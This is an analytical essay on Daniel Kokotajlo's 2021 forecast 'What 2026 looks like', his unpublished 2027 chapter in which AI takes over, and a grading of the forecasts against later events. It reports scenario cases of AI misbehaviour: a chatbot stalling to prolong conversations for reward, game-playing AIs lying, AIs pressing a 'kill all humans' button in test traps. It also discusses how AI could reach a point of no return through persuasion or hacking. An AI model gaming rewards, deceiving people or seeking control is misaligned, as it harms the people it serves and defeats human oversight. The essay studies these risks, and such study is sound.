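# The Unwritten Ending of Kokotajlo's "What 2026 Looks Like", and AI 2027 as Its Continuation

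## What the 2021 scenario said and where it stopped

*What 2026 looks like* is an imagined year-by-year history of artificial intelligence from 2022 to 2026. Daniel Kokotajlo published it on 6 August 2021 on LessWrong, an online forum where members often discuss the risks of advanced AI. He meant it as the first part of a longer story and promised to continue it. He later led the team behind AI 2027, a second scenario published in April 2025 that goes past the point where the first one stops.

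In 2021 Kokotajlo worked at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a London research group of about fourteen people that studies the worst outcomes advanced AI might bring, especially suffering on an enormous scale. Its *Plans for 2022 & Review of 2021* lists him as one of three research leads and mentions AI forecasting as the most notable of his continuing projects. Earlier that year, in *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute*, he had asked what engineers could build with the methods of 2020 and a trillion times more computing power. (An OOM, or order of magnitude, is a factor of ten.) He gave a 90% chance that they would get AI as consequential as the industrial revolution. Ajeya Cotra, whose forecasting model he was responding to, gave roughly 50%. So before he wrote the scenario, he was already convinced that existing methods would achieve a great deal with enough computing power.

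When the scenario was published, almost sixteen months before ChatGPT, the best known language model was GPT-3, which OpenAI had introduced in 2020. A language model predicts the next piece of a text, and GPT-3 could do a new task given a few examples in its input. It had 175 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, compared with 1.5 billion in GPT-2. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), a summary of a discussion about GPT-3, records that participants were surprised such abilities had come merely from a bigger model and more data. Several of them expected the trend to hold for much larger models.

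### How he wrote it, and why

Kokotajlo wrote the scenario for the Vignettes Workshop, an online event he organised in June 2021 with Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group. A vignette here is a concrete, dated story of one possible future, written to make vague expectations specific. In *Vignettes workshop*, Kokotajlo (2021) proposed that participants write plausible histories, criticise the implausible parts of each other's ("Wouldn't the US government do something at that point?"), revise them and repeat. He did not ask for literary merit. AI Impacts' *AI Vignettes Project* (2021) describes the wider effort, whose organisers wanted to check whether abstract views about AI, including both extinction scenarios and supposedly safe ones, have any plausible concrete version.

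His method was to write a history of 2022, take that history as given, and ask what would most plausibly follow from it in 2023. Then he took both years as given and wrote 2024, and so on. Statisticians call this conditioning, and it has a consequence that is easy to miss. The probability of the whole story is a product:

P(2022 to 2026) = P(2022) × P(2023 | 2022) × P(2024 | 2022, 2023) × P(2025 | 2022 to 2024) × P(2026 | 2022 to 2025)

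The bar means "given". Suppose, for illustration, that each chapter has even odds of being broadly right if the earlier ones are. Then the chance that all five are broadly right is about 3%. A story can therefore be the author's best guess at every step and still be very unlikely as a whole. Kokotajlo told Clara Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, that a full story is far less likely to come true than a few targeted claims, and that he thinks of stories as a complement to ordinary forecasting.

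One reason to write such a scenario is that the writer learns from working out the details. A future that sounded reasonable in outline may turn out to be implausible, and an outlandish one may turn out to need only ordinary steps. Kokotajlo also thought that in most stories the author picks an ending first and arranges events to reach it, whereas real events are not arranged toward an ending.

Kokotajlo also complained that the debate was too abstract. People argued over "timelines" (guesses at when some level of AI will arrive) and over takeoff, the period in which AI progress speeds up sharply because AI does the research. LessWrong's *AI Takeoff* gives the usual distinction between a soft takeoff, which lasts years or decades, and a much quicker hard one. Two people could use these words and imagine quite different futures. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, had written stories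 of AI catastrophe that many found helpful, but they lacked dates and numbers. Kokotajlo quoted Buck Shlegeris, another safety researcher, who wanted somebody to write down world GDP for every year until the "insane intelligence explosion" and admitted that he could not produce even one consistent trajectory unless takeoff was ridiculously fast. Kokotajlo's story gives no GDP figures, only remarks that AI has not visibly changed growth.

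Kokotajlo admitted that he had to make things up, and that at several points he found his own next step implausible but could think of nothing better. He expected the real world to "diverge quickly" from the story. Still, he claimed to know of no trajectory that was as detailed and clearly more plausible, and the post's first title, which survives in a copy on another forum, was *What 2026 looks like (Daniel's median future)*. He wrote that anyone who later held the divergence against him should produce their own vignette from 2021 that was equally detailed and more accurate. The challenge was slightly convenient, since he had just called vignettes a neglected approach and few rivals would exist, but it is a sensible comparison for a story that was bound to contain errors.

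### 2022 and 2023: chatbots and hype

In the story's 2022, GPT-3 is obsolete. OpenAI, Google, Facebook and DeepMind all have "multimodal transformers" of about its size. The transformer is the neural network design behind GPT-3, and "multimodal" means the models learn from images and video as well as text. The companies fine-tune them, or train them further for narrower purposes such as answering questions correctly or chatting. The chatbots are erratic, and intellectuals consider them shallow, but people pay for them because they are fun. The day after posting, Kokotajlo learned that chatbots in China already brought in $420 million a year and had 10 million active users. He added a note predicting that the global market would grow faster than the 30% a year he had seen projected.

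The same chapter introduces the first "bureaucracies", Kokotajlo's word for many model calls organised into one system. His earlier *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* gives the example of a fact-checker. One call divides a text into paragraphs, the next extracts the factual claims from each paragraph, another turns every claim into a search query, and a last one compares the search results with the claim. A larger bureaucracy that writes articles can then use the whole fact-checker as a single step. The instructions at each stage are written in ordinary language, hence the name "prompt programming". In the story, people dream of assistants that work this way, where a user could type "Buy me a USB stick" and the system would compare prices and place the order, but the 2022 versions aren't much use yet. Kokotajlo told Collier that a bureaucracy is basically what people now call an agent framework.

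By 2023 the biggest models have about half a trillion parameters. Each costs hundreds of millions of dollars, takes a year to train and uses a significant fraction of the output of chip makers such as NVIDIA. Revenue covers the training costs within a year or so. Venture capitalists invest heavily in startups whose apps mostly don't work, and commentators argue about whether the models have common sense. Self-driving cars and delivery drones are still a distant prospect.

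In the 2023 chapter, almost half of the people who worry about AI risk expect "some sort of point-of-no-return" by 2030. The phrase goes back to an earlier post by Kokotajlo, *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*. A takeover is AI systems gaining control that humans can no longer take back. Kokotajlo argued that the date to watch is the one on which people trying to reduce the risk lose the power to do so, perhaps years before AIs openly rule the world, which is how most people picture a takeover. He gave three examples. In one, several projects are about to build superhuman AI that nobody knows how to align, and there is no time left to persuade them to stop. In another, weaker AIs have become so profitable that political opposition blocks any slowdown. In the third, AI is good at little except persuasion, but that alone has made public debate so tribal that no government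 or company will take the danger seriously. This last example explains why the later chapters spend so long on propaganda.

### 2024: bigger models stall and propaganda spreads

No company trains a substantially bigger model in 2024. Companies spend their money on fine-tuning and on distillation, which means training a small model to imitate a large one. The largest training run therefore still uses about 5×10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), which are individual arithmetic steps such as additions or multiplications.

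*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, shows how to calculate the number of operations used to train it. Each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition for every token (a word or part of a word). Calculating how to adjust the parameters roughly triples the number of operations, to six per parameter per token. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, which required about 3.14×10^23 operations. Kokotajlo's figure is about 160 times as large.

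The chip shortage eases because the industry has had time to build new factories. China and the United States fight a "full-on chip battle" with export controls and tariffs, but hardware progress barely slows, partly because AI now helps design chips. Some apps that were broken the year before begin to work, but the hype fades. The lonely man in a basement whose only friend is a chatbot becomes a common stereotype. Any effect of AI on GDP is too small to detect.

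The models are not very "agentic", meaning that they don't pursue goals over many steps. A single forward pass (one run of data through the network) resembles a snap judgement. Some bureaucracies have the model write notes for its next pass, but it gets distracted and ends up writing gibberish. The models don't deceive anyone cleverly either, and nobody gets an obvious warning of worse to come. When a company rewards a chatbot for long conversations, the chatbot stalls to prolong them, people notice, and the company changes the reward.

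In the scenario, Russia and others use language models to produce more propaganda for less money. Publishers fine-tune models to write headlines and opening paragraphs that hold attention, and some train them directly on whether polls find that readers have moved towards a chosen opinion. Political campaigns do this heavily before what Kokotajlo calls "Harris' election". Social networks scan posts for hate speech, and one adjusts its feed to make users less likely to write anything objectionable in the next 48 hours. Chatbots are also rewarded for persuading people to adopt better views. The Chinese government goes further with all of this than Western companies do. Grace objected to the scenario's claim that most Americans get their news from sites like Twitter and Reddit, and Kokotajlo added a note conceding that he had probably exaggerated.

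A year before the scenario, in *Persuasion Tools*, Kokotajlo (2020) had expected progress in AI persuasion to be "gradual and slow", with defences improving alongside it. But in the story's 2026, the tools have improved "surprisingly fast".

### 2025: Diplomacy and longer thinking

The scenario's milestone for 2025 is that AIs play the game Diplomacy as well as human experts. Players negotiate in private and form and break alliances, so winning takes conversation as well as calculation. The AIs' developers put a large pretrained model inside a bureaucracy and train the whole system by reinforcement learning, which rewards it for good results. To stop the system from learning only how to beat other AIs, they build a website where it can play humans, which attracts a million people.

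AI developers now focus less on making models bigger and more on letting them run longer, in bureaucracies of various designs, before giving an answer. The models have "trillions" of parameters, which is hard to reconcile with half a trillion in 2023 and nothing substantially bigger in 2024. Better selection of training data and similar tricks have cut the computation a large model needs to a tenth of the 2020 amount, and the price of computation has also fallen to a tenth, so a model that would have cost a billion dollars in 2020 now costs ten million. Kokotajlo took these trends from Cotra's forecast, sped them up by about half, and assumed that companies would be a little less willing to spend than she thought.

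Alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend, start asking the models whether a bigger version would kill everyone. They also set traps in which an AI could seemingly gain by treachery, and in some of these an AI presses a "kill all humans" button. The press loves these results, but few people change their minds, because other researchers can contrive settings in which the AI refuses to press the button or explains that Islam is true. Kokotajlo described the Islam example to Collier as a kind of control group. If a model can be coaxed into asserting nearly anything, an alarming statement from it is weak evidence of what it would do.

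### 2026: assistants, a divided internet and chatbots with opinions

The last chapter begins, "The age of the AI assistant has finally dawned." The Diplomacy technique has combined the general knowledge of language models with the goal-directedness of game-playing AIs. People can chat with an avatar while it plays video games with them, and assistants do the serious economic work that people in 2021 had hoped to do with GPT-3. Money pours into startups, the stock market goes wild, and another chip shortage begins as demand exceeds what factories can produce.

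World GDP growth has not accelerated in the story, but for Kokotajlo this does not mean that the point of no return is far away. He had argued in his post on the date of takeover that this point might come years before world output first doubles within four years. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* explains that Christiano characterises takeoff by economic growth rates, a measure Kokotajlo did not share.

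In the scenario, the internet has split into four territories, under the Western left, the Western right, the Chinese Communist Party and Vladimir Putin. Each has its own censorship and propaganda, and most people stay inside one and absorb its opinions without noticing. Kokotajlo's reason for the small number is that models that censor and persuade are expensive to build, so small firms rent Google's and accept the slant that comes with them. A "Christian Coalition" does build its own email client, social network and payment system, but they are buggy and its propaganda is years behind. Regulations are patchy, Western governments are close to paralysis, and people call it a miracle that the United States has avoided civil war.

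The chapter closes with what Kokotajlo calls "chatbot class consciousness", after the Marxist term for a class's awareness of its own position. Hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots regularly, and millions of times a day somebody asks one what it feels or wants. Training discourages ignorant answers, so chatbots learn a lot about what they are, and it discourages inconsistent answers because those embarrass the company. Each time a reply offends people and screenshots spread, the company adjusts the rewards. Kokotajlo thought users would be bored by a chatbot that denied having feelings, so his chatbots talk of pain and pleasure, complain that the system is rigged, and wish for a world in which humans and AIs live in harmony. Some companies try to forbid such talk, but users get around the ban, and the companies settle for a disclaimer with links to scientific discussion. Chatbots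 from the other territories learn different opinions.

The final published paragraph is mostly questions about whether the chatbots have the feelings they describe, and whether they believe what they say about politics, knowingly deceive people, or have no thoughts at all. Kokotajlo writes that many people claim to know, but if anyone in 2026 does know, they cannot convince the others.

Kokotajlo posted these five years to get feedback that would help him write 2027 and later years, and he intended to continue until the story reached "singularity/extinction/utopia/etc." By singularity he means the end of takeoff, when technology advances far beyond what humans can follow. The list leaves the ending open, as it should for a method that starts from the present, but he already had an unfinished draft of 2027 in which AI takes over.

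## The 2027 chapter that Kokotajlo drafted but did not publish

When Kokotajlo posted *What 2026 looks like* in 2021, he promised readers more years but did not mention that he had already started on 2027. He told them about sixteen months later, in a long comment under the post. The comment dates from about December 2022, since he refers in it to the public's reaction to ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 30 November of that year, and in a reply further down he compares his old expectations with "the models of december 2022".

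### What Kokotajlo said about the draft

His comment reviews his own story and opens with small corrections. He had become less worried about AI propaganda, though he could not say why and wondered whether he was just in a better mood. A month earlier he had felt "mildly bad" about putting chatbots at the centre of the story, but ChatGPT's reception reassured him. AI had learned to play Diplomacy sooner than he expected, by a method less useful for other tasks. His timelines had shortened somewhat, mostly because of public information rather than anything he had seen inside OpenAI, where he now worked. He still sent people to the story when they asked what he thought would happen.

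In what he labelled an "important note", Kokotajlo says that his median when he wrote the scenario was "something like 2029", meaning he gave even odds of advanced AI by about that year. As he worked through the story, takeover began to look imminent, and in the 2027 draft it happens. Takeoff begins in the same chapter, but he had not written much about it. He thought the story would probably have reached the singularity and Dyson swarms (vast fleets of solar collectors orbiting the sun) in 2028 or 2029. Later in the comment he gives a slightly wider range for the singularity, 2027 to 2029.

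So in the draft, AI takes control early in takeoff, or at least well before its end. The order is different in AI 2027. The blogger Scott Alexander (2025), who helped write that scenario, summarises it in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* as superintelligence by early 2028 and a possible move against humans from 2030, once AI has automated enough of the economy to manage without them. The draft's AIs would have had to take control with much less capability and automation. Kokotajlo may have been using "takeover" loosely for the earlier point of no return, but he did not say so.

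Kokotajlo also did not say whether one AI system takes over or many do, whether they use persuasion, hacking, money or force, whether people notice in time to resist, or what happens to people afterwards. The draft's length is unknown, and he does not appear to have released it or described it again. When he went through the 2021 scenario year by year with Collier in 2026, and then compared it with AI 2027, neither of them mentioned the draft.

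The public record of the 2027 draft is therefore a few sentences that Kokotajlo wrote from memory more than a year later, and he had the most interest in how the story looked. The dates have some support from a summary document he wrote in 2021, "The Master Argument for <10-year Timelines", whose title fits a median of 2029. He has mentioned it on the Effective Altruism Forum, where he posts as kokotajlod. We have only his word for the plot, but there is little reason to doubt it, since he was volunteering a prediction that could soon embarrass him.

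A takeover in 2027 can be reconciled with Kokotajlo's median of 2029. He did not specify which event the median was for. If he meant the singularity, the draft was roughly on schedule, and the takeover came first. A median also covers every future the forecaster can imagine, including those in which progress stalls in 2023 and never quite recovers. By the end of 2026, the story had assumed five years without a stall. Anyone who knew that those years had happened would expect the rest sooner than someone forecasting from 2021.

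### Why the story stopped

Kokotajlo gave his first explanation in the same comment. He found takeover "difficult and confusing" to write about and wanted to put the finished years online before dealing with it, so the story stopped where it did in August 2021. In the months that followed, he "never got around to" completing 2027, though he didn't explain why in the comment.

He did not say what confused him, but the method must have been harder to apply. For most of 2022 to 2026, he had to work out what companies, governments and users would do next with somewhat better models. In a takeover, AI systems trying to outwit people take many of the decisive steps, and the writer has to guess at moves he might never think of himself. After AI 2027 came out, Kokotajlo said it felt more speculative to him than the 2021 scenario had at the time, because the earlier story followed fairly ordinary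 growth in AI abilities, while the new one had to continue through an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI.

When Kokotajlo announced AI 2027 in April 2025, he gave a blunter explanation for ending his 2021 story at 2026. He had meant to keep predicting all the way to AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a human can) and beyond, but he "chickened out". This agrees with his 2022 comment if the difficulty of the next chapter scared him. It could also mean that he did not want to put his name to a story in which AI takes over the world in six years, which would have sounded much stranger in 2021 than it does now. The 2022 comment probably deserves more weight than a self-mocking line in an announcement, because it is more specific and closer to the events. Still, "chickened out" suggests a failure of nerve, which the 2022 comment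 doesn't mention.

Alexander writes that OpenAI hired Kokotajlo for its policy team a year after the post, that the job limited how far he could speculate in public, and that the promised sequel never appeared. Most readers will infer that the job prevented the sequel, though Alexander does not quite say so. The job could explain only part of the time the chapter went unpublished, because Kokotajlo was free to finish it in August 2021 and for roughly a year afterwards, and didn't. The restriction may well have mattered from about the summer of 2022 until he left OpenAI in mid-2024.

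Kokotajlo did say publicly, while he worked at OpenAI, that his story ended in an AI takeover in 2027. But a leading AI company could easily allow an employee to publish a paragraph about an old draft and still object to a detailed new forecast with rival companies and governments as characters.

Kokotajlo's actions when he resigned fit Alexander's account. Luisa Rodriguez, introducing him on the 80,000 Hours podcast, said that he gave up millions of dollars in equity by refusing to sign a non-disparagement agreement, so that he could speak openly about his concerns over AI safety. Such an agreement governs what people say after they leave, so we can infer little from it about the rules he worked under before. But Alexander says the new scenario was under way in the summer of 2024, very soon after Kokotajlo left. By then he also had collaborators, unlike in 2021, and that may have helped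 as much as the freedom to speak.

### Whether the published years already implied a takeover

Kokotajlo disclosed the draft because he thought many readers had misunderstood the published part. People who expected advanced AI to be more than twenty years away had read the story and found it about right. He believed that if they pictured those events actually happening, they would see them as strong evidence that "crazy shit was about to go down". He wrote that the trends and models behind the story predicted the takeover, and that the story was "flesh on those bones".

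He then challenged readers to consider which abilities AI needs to speed up AI research and which it needs to take over, and to look for one that the story does not already show, "at least in some weak but rapidly-strengthening form". He asked anyone who found one to tell him, and said he was hoping for an obstacle he had overlooked.

The longest exchange that followed was about whether a Dyson swarm could be built within eight years. One commenter put the chance that no swarm would be built by then at 99.9999%, because building one would take physics-breaking technology and a significant share of GDP. Kokotajlo replied that it would break no known law of physics, and that self-copying machines could start from a small, cheap "seed" and finish within a year or two. He added that he would rather hear disagreements about events up to 2026.

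How well the challenge holds up depends on interpretation, because Kokotajlo did not list the passages he had in mind. On one reading, the published chapters describe AI with many of the abilities needed for takeover but far fewer of those needed for research.

Persuasion is the clearest case. By 2026 the story's AI systems have spent years practicing it on a huge audience. When researchers ask the Diplomacy-playing AIs "will you betray me?", the AIs often lie, and nobody minds, because the game requires it. The same technology then runs the assistants that people rely on, while Western governments are in no state to respond to an emergency. If Kokotajlo was right that persuasion alone could bring about a point of no return, the story contains most of the conditions for one.

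The published years still have gaps. No AI in them breaks into computers, copies itself to a machine its owners don't control, or runs a weapon or a factory. AI hacking was already a plausible idea at the time. Another forum member posted alternative predictions under the story in which AI became so good at hacking by 2026 that cyberattacks caused global turmoil, and Kokotajlo thanked this person for the suggestions. Throughout the story, governments, campaigns and companies also decide what the models' propaganda should persuade people of, and the last chapter deliberately leaves open whether the chatbots want anything. Kokotajlo's challenge covers only abilities, so a missing motive does not count against him, but an AI takeover needs a motive, or at least behaviour that amounts to one.

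AI research is where the challenge runs into trouble. The published text has only scattered signs of AI contributing to it:

- In 2023, people worried about AI risk start a big project to automate interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a neural network. Kokotajlo's reason is that looking through pictures of neurons is boring and takes many hours. The story never returns to the project.
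- In 2024, AI helps to design chips, which saves some human talent and time. The overall effect is "small but growing".
- In 2025, AI models write convincingly in the style of LessWrong, but their ideas about alignment are mostly plausible-sounding garbage. One good idea gets reported, and it was probably luck.

In 2025, human experts still invent the new bureaucracies, trying one after another. Kokotajlo jokingly calls this "grad-student descent", a pun on gradient descent, the standard procedure for training a neural network. In 2026, assistants become useful for serious economic work, which presumably includes programming, but the chapter never shows them speeding up an AI company's research. The closest it comes is a remark, in a passage about propaganda and polarisation, that social trends seem to be accelerating, "perhaps because AI is helping out".

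Kokotajlo could reply that these abilities are "weak", which is all he required. But almost any ability exists in some weak form once a model can write fluent text, so his claim depends on whether the abilities are also "rapidly-strengthening". The story gives rates of improvement for hardware and training methods but not for the ability to come up with good research ideas, and it reports almost none of that ability in 2025.

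Kokotajlo later told Collier that the 2021 scenario runs from models that predict text, through models that generate it and models that reason in writing before they answer, to agents. He said AI 2027 needs further transitions, including very large groups of agents working together, models that keep learning while in use, completely new architectures and the intelligence explosion itself. He was explaining why the second scenario was harder to get right, but the list also partly answers the challenge of 2022. Of these transitions, the 2021 scenario includes bureaucracies and some early work on continual learning, but nothing about completely new architectures or an intelligence explosion.

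This makes the readers with long timelines look less careless than Kokotajlo suggested. In the story, computation has grown 160-fold since GPT-3 and better methods bring a tenfold saving. Together these equal roughly 1,600 times GPT-3's computation, or a little over three orders of magnitude in five years. Kokotajlo's 90% forecast from earlier in 2021 was about twelve orders of magnitude. A reader who thought AI would need all twelve to rival the industrial revolution could accept every event up to 2026 and, at the same pace, still not expect such AI until about 2039, or later if companies could not keep raising their spending.

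Kokotajlo has a fairly good reply to this. If three orders of magnitude are enough for working agents and expert negotiators, it is hard to believe that the rest of the way takes nine more. A reader who found the 2026 chapter plausible should at least have moved their dates earlier. How much earlier depends on whether original research is another skill that comes with scale, as conversation and Diplomacy do in the story, or something the methods of 2021 would have kept failing at.

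## How accurate the published years proved

Kokotajlo never released his 2027 draft, so only the years he published can be compared with what happened. Alexander gave the most favorable verdict, writing in Astral Codex Ten in April 2025 that "He got it all right," but he then listed exceptions. The United States restricted chip exports to China in late 2022, not in 2024 as Kokotajlo had predicted. AI beat people at Diplomacy in late 2022 rather than 2025, and the expected rise in AI propaganda never came. Alexander had a reason to be generous, because he was introducing AI 2027 and the older story served as a credential for it.

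### A count of the first three years

A few weeks earlier, on 24 February, Jonny Spicer had posted a more systematic review on LessWrong, *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025). He went through the chapters for 2022 to 2024 and noted everything he could reasonably treat as a meaningful prediction, with or without a number. For example, he counted "The hype is building" as a prediction about 2022.

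Each claim got two scores, under a scheme that the research firm Arb had used to evaluate famous futurists. Correctness was 0 for unambiguously wrong, 1 for ambiguous or a near miss, and 2 for unambiguously right. Difficulty ran from 1 to 5:

- 1: common knowledge at the time
- 2: what most experts already expected
- 3: a guess, but in line with existing trends
- 4: ahead of the trend, or strangely specific
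- 5: real foresight, with no trend behind it

Multiplying the two gives a "smartness" score with a maximum of 10. Spicer spent about an hour on the grading, relying mostly on intuition and doing a quick search when he was particularly unsure.

| Year | Right | Partly right or ambiguous | Wrong | Claims | Share fully right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 9 | 78% |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 10 | 50% |
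| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 16 | 44% |
| All | 19 | 9 | 7 | 35 | 54% |

Spicer printed totals of 8 partly right and 6 wrong, but a commenter noticed that his yearly figures add up to 9 and 7, so the last row uses those. His printed totals come to 33 claims, the number of predictions he says he recorded. The other two may be claims about 2022 that he had missed and that were found by o3-mini, an OpenAI model he was testing as an automatic grader. He gives the average correctness as 1.43, but the counts give 1.34 for 35 claims and 1.39 for 33, so his figure is only approximate. With either count, a little over half the claims were fully right.

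Accuracy falls from year to year, as expected when each chapter builds on guesses in the one before, but with so few claims the decline could be due to chance. If the 14 fully right claims from 2022 and 2024 were distributed at random among the 25 claims for those two years, 2022 would get seven or more of them about 11% of the time.

Spicer also compared Kokotajlo, who scored 3.37 for smartness, with Isaac Asimov, whom Arb had scored at 0.82 for correctness and 2.50 for smartness. Spicer calls the comparison somewhat unfair, and it is weak. Asimov predicted an average of 36 years ahead, and Kokotajlo at most about three and a half. Different people graded their predictions. A grader in 2025 also has to judge how surprising a claim would have been in 2021, which is hard once the claim has come true.

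Spicer's grading is also less convincing because it was not entirely independent. He changed several correctness scores after showing them to Eli Lifland, who was working with Kokotajlo on AI 2027 at the time. Lifland did not review every prediction carefully or endorse every score, and Spicer does not say whether the changes raised or lowered the scores.

### Technology: mostly right, by the wrong route

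Spicer had the impression that the specific technical claims were more accurate than those about society, and the other reviews bear him out. One of the calls he found most impressive was that revenue in 2023 would cover training costs within a year or so. When Collier interviewed Kokotajlo for the magazine Asterisk in 2026, she pointed out that OpenAI's revenue was running at more than $2 billion a year by the end of 2023, while training a leading model cost upwards of $100 million. (Revenue that covers training is not profit, since companies also pay for staff and for running the models.)

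Kokotajlo told Collier that he had correctly forecast every step from text predictors to agents, and roughly when each would come. The "notes to self" in his story are what researchers now call chain of thought, text that a model writes for its own use while working out an answer. In the 2024 chapter the notes drift into gibberish, and in 2025 it becomes popular to let models run longer before answering. The first widely used reasoning models came out between late 2024 and early 2025, so the story's date was very close. He said he only asked what the obvious next step from existing technology was, and "kind of got lucky" with the exact years.

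Kokotajlo was wrong about how agents would arrive. In the story they grow out of the AIs that play Diplomacy. Meta's Diplomacy AI, Cicero, appeared in 2022, three years earlier than in the story, and little followed from it. Kokotajlo recalls that it matched human players only as long as they did not know they were playing an AI. The agents of 2025 came from training on mathematics, coding and web research, and he told Collier that his version was "totally wrong". This error matters because his whole method was to work out how one development would lead to the next. Scoring each claim separately would mostly miss it, since the Diplomacy AI would count as early and the agents as correct.

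The grade can also depend on which evidence the grader picks. Kokotajlo predicted that the largest training run of 2024 would use about 5×10^25 operations. Spicer first compared this with DeepSeek's V3, which used 3.5×10^24, less than a tenth as much. After a commenter suggested xAI's Grok-2, which used 3×10^25, Spicer switched to that. Grok-2 is a much closer match, but the forecast was about the largest run anywhere, so the right comparison was the model that used the most operations.

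Reviewers disagree about 2024 more than any other year. Spicer considers the prediction that no model would be "substantially bigger" one of Kokotajlo's best. Collier told Kokotajlo that companies had shifted somewhat towards efficiency but did train bigger models that year, and Kokotajlo did not dispute this. Both views are defensible because the story never specifies how much bigger a model has to be. Spicer also lists the fading hype of 2024 as one of the two claims that seemed most off to him, but a commenter under his post thought that passage was "completely on the money".

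Nobody defends the other prediction, that new factories would ease the chip shortage in 2024. Spicer counted seven chip factories that opened between 2022 and 2024. Three seemed capable of making chips relevant to AI, but none could make the most advanced ones. Collier thought that nearly all the planned factories were late and that the shortage had got worse, especially for the fast memory that AI chips need. Kokotajlo agreed that he had overestimated how quickly companies could build factories and how much AI would help with chip design.

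Collier then asked whether people who expect rapid AI progress tend to underestimate how long things take in the physical world. Kokotajlo called this a myth, saying that he had not predicted robots everywhere and had "said no self-driving cars". He meant a line in the 2023 chapter, which says self-driving cars and drone delivery "don't seem to be happening anytime soon". He should probably not claim it as a success. Fortune reported in November 2026, in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, that Waymo's driverless cars were giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets. California had barred them from its freeways that month, and Waymo had paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, but the service exists three years after 2023. The miss still supports his reply to Collier. He was too optimistic about factories and too pessimistic about cars, which does not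 look like a consistent bias, though these are only two cases.

He at first overestimated the models themselves and later underestimated them. He admitted under *What 2026 looks like* that he had expected the models of December 2022 to be somewhat better than those the public could use. By early 2025, Spicer found the predictions too pessimistic about capabilities. The change may have come as early as 2023, a year in which the story has commentators still arguing about common sense. That spring, Stanford Law School's *GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam* (2023) reported that GPT-4 had passed both the multiple-choice and the written parts of the US bar exam. A model released in late 2022 had failed the multiple-choice part.

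### Propaganda and the divided internet

Kokotajlo's largest miss was AI propaganda and censorship, the subject he gave the most space. They fill much of the 2024 and 2026 chapters, and by the end of the story they have split the internet and left Western governments close to paralysis. He told Collier that he "basically missed this". Later in the interview he was less sure, and thought the effect could be as large as in the story without anyone noticing, or close to nothing. By the end of the exchange he settled on "probably just wrong".

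He explained that in 2021 large technology companies had seemed to him to lean left and to use moderation to influence public debate. He assumed that they would soon use AI to do this better and that their opponents would build separate services in response. Instead, this kind of moderation went out of favour, and some of the companies moved towards Donald Trump. (The story also refers to "Harris' election" in 2024, which reads as though Kamala Harris won.) Collier added that models from different makers, including Chinese ones, give similar answers to many controversial questions, and that developers have found it hard to build in a political slant.

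Kokotajlo replied that a competent manipulator would tilt a chatbot's answers very slightly instead of making it preach, and that the evidence would be in how users changed over many conversations rather than in any single answer. This is a reasonable warning, but an effect that outsiders can't detect can't count as evidence that the prediction was correct. He also doubted that companies were doing this, since no whistleblower had come forward.

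He was slower to give up his prediction of separate internets. In early 2025, in a comment on Spicer's post, he conceded that the Mormon-built network of his 2026 chapter "totally didn't happen", but noted that Elon Musk had bought Twitter and Trump had created Truth Social, and joked that things might be "basically on track". When he spoke to Collier, he called the prediction a failure because plenty of left-wing users had stayed on Twitter. New networks such as Bluesky do sort people by politics to some extent. Kokotajlo had expected the split because AI would make censorship and persuasion so effective, but people seem to have started rival networks without needing AI.

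This miss matters more to the unpublished chapter than the others do. The published years develop persuasion more fully than any other takeover ability, and it leaves their governments helpless. If the 2027 draft relied on a public already divided and steered by AI, it started from conditions that did not arise. The miss matters much less if the draft's AIs took over by hacking or force.

### The 2026 chapter in December 2026

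Spicer stopped at 2024, and Collier and Kokotajlo spoke while much of 2026 was still ahead. The year is now nearly over, and the story's opening claim for 2026, that the age of the AI assistant has dawned, looks right. OpenAI's agents, called Dots, can browse the web, send email and buy things through whatever accounts the user connects. Fortune's December article *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* reported that OpenAI had launched them in September and had just opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month. CNA's October article *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* reported that, according to Mark Zuckerberg, people in the United States and Canada had set up more than 10 million accounts for Muse, Meta's rival agent, in a month and a half. An assistant that can buy a USB stick, the story's old example, became a consumer product in the year Kokotajlo chose.

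Kokotajlo also predicted that assistants would play video games with their users. That hasn't become a selling point, and progress in games has been slow. According to *hurtling through 2026* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 beat the children's game Pokémon Red for the first time in May, after about 112,000 steps. Kokotajlo told Collier that he should have done a rough calculation. Most games are visual and many run in real time, so playing them requires a model to process a huge number of images, and offering the feature would bring in little extra money.

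In the chapter, a new chip shortage starts just when manufacturers think they have caught up. There is a shortage in reality, but no relief came before it. Jack Clark, who writes a newsletter on AI, has discussed an argument by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that computing power may become ten or more times as expensive in the coming years. This is a forecast, but it would make little sense if supply were comfortable. The chip battle with China, which began two years earlier than in the story, has also widened. In November Nvidia stopped sending AI chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, having already halted sales to China, according to the press reports collected in AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026).

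In the story, world GDP growth has not accelerated in 2026. Kokotajlo mentioned this to Collier as a sign that, if anything, he had underestimated how far AI would spread through the economy. He also cited the number of chatbot users, which is in the hundreds of millions in the story and which he put in the billions in reality. The GDP claim is still hard to grade, because full figures for 2026 will not exist until well into 2027, and a growth rate does not show how much of the growth came from AI. It was also a safe claim, and would probably get a 2 for difficulty on Spicer's scale, since few economists in 2021 expected AI to speed up world growth within five years.

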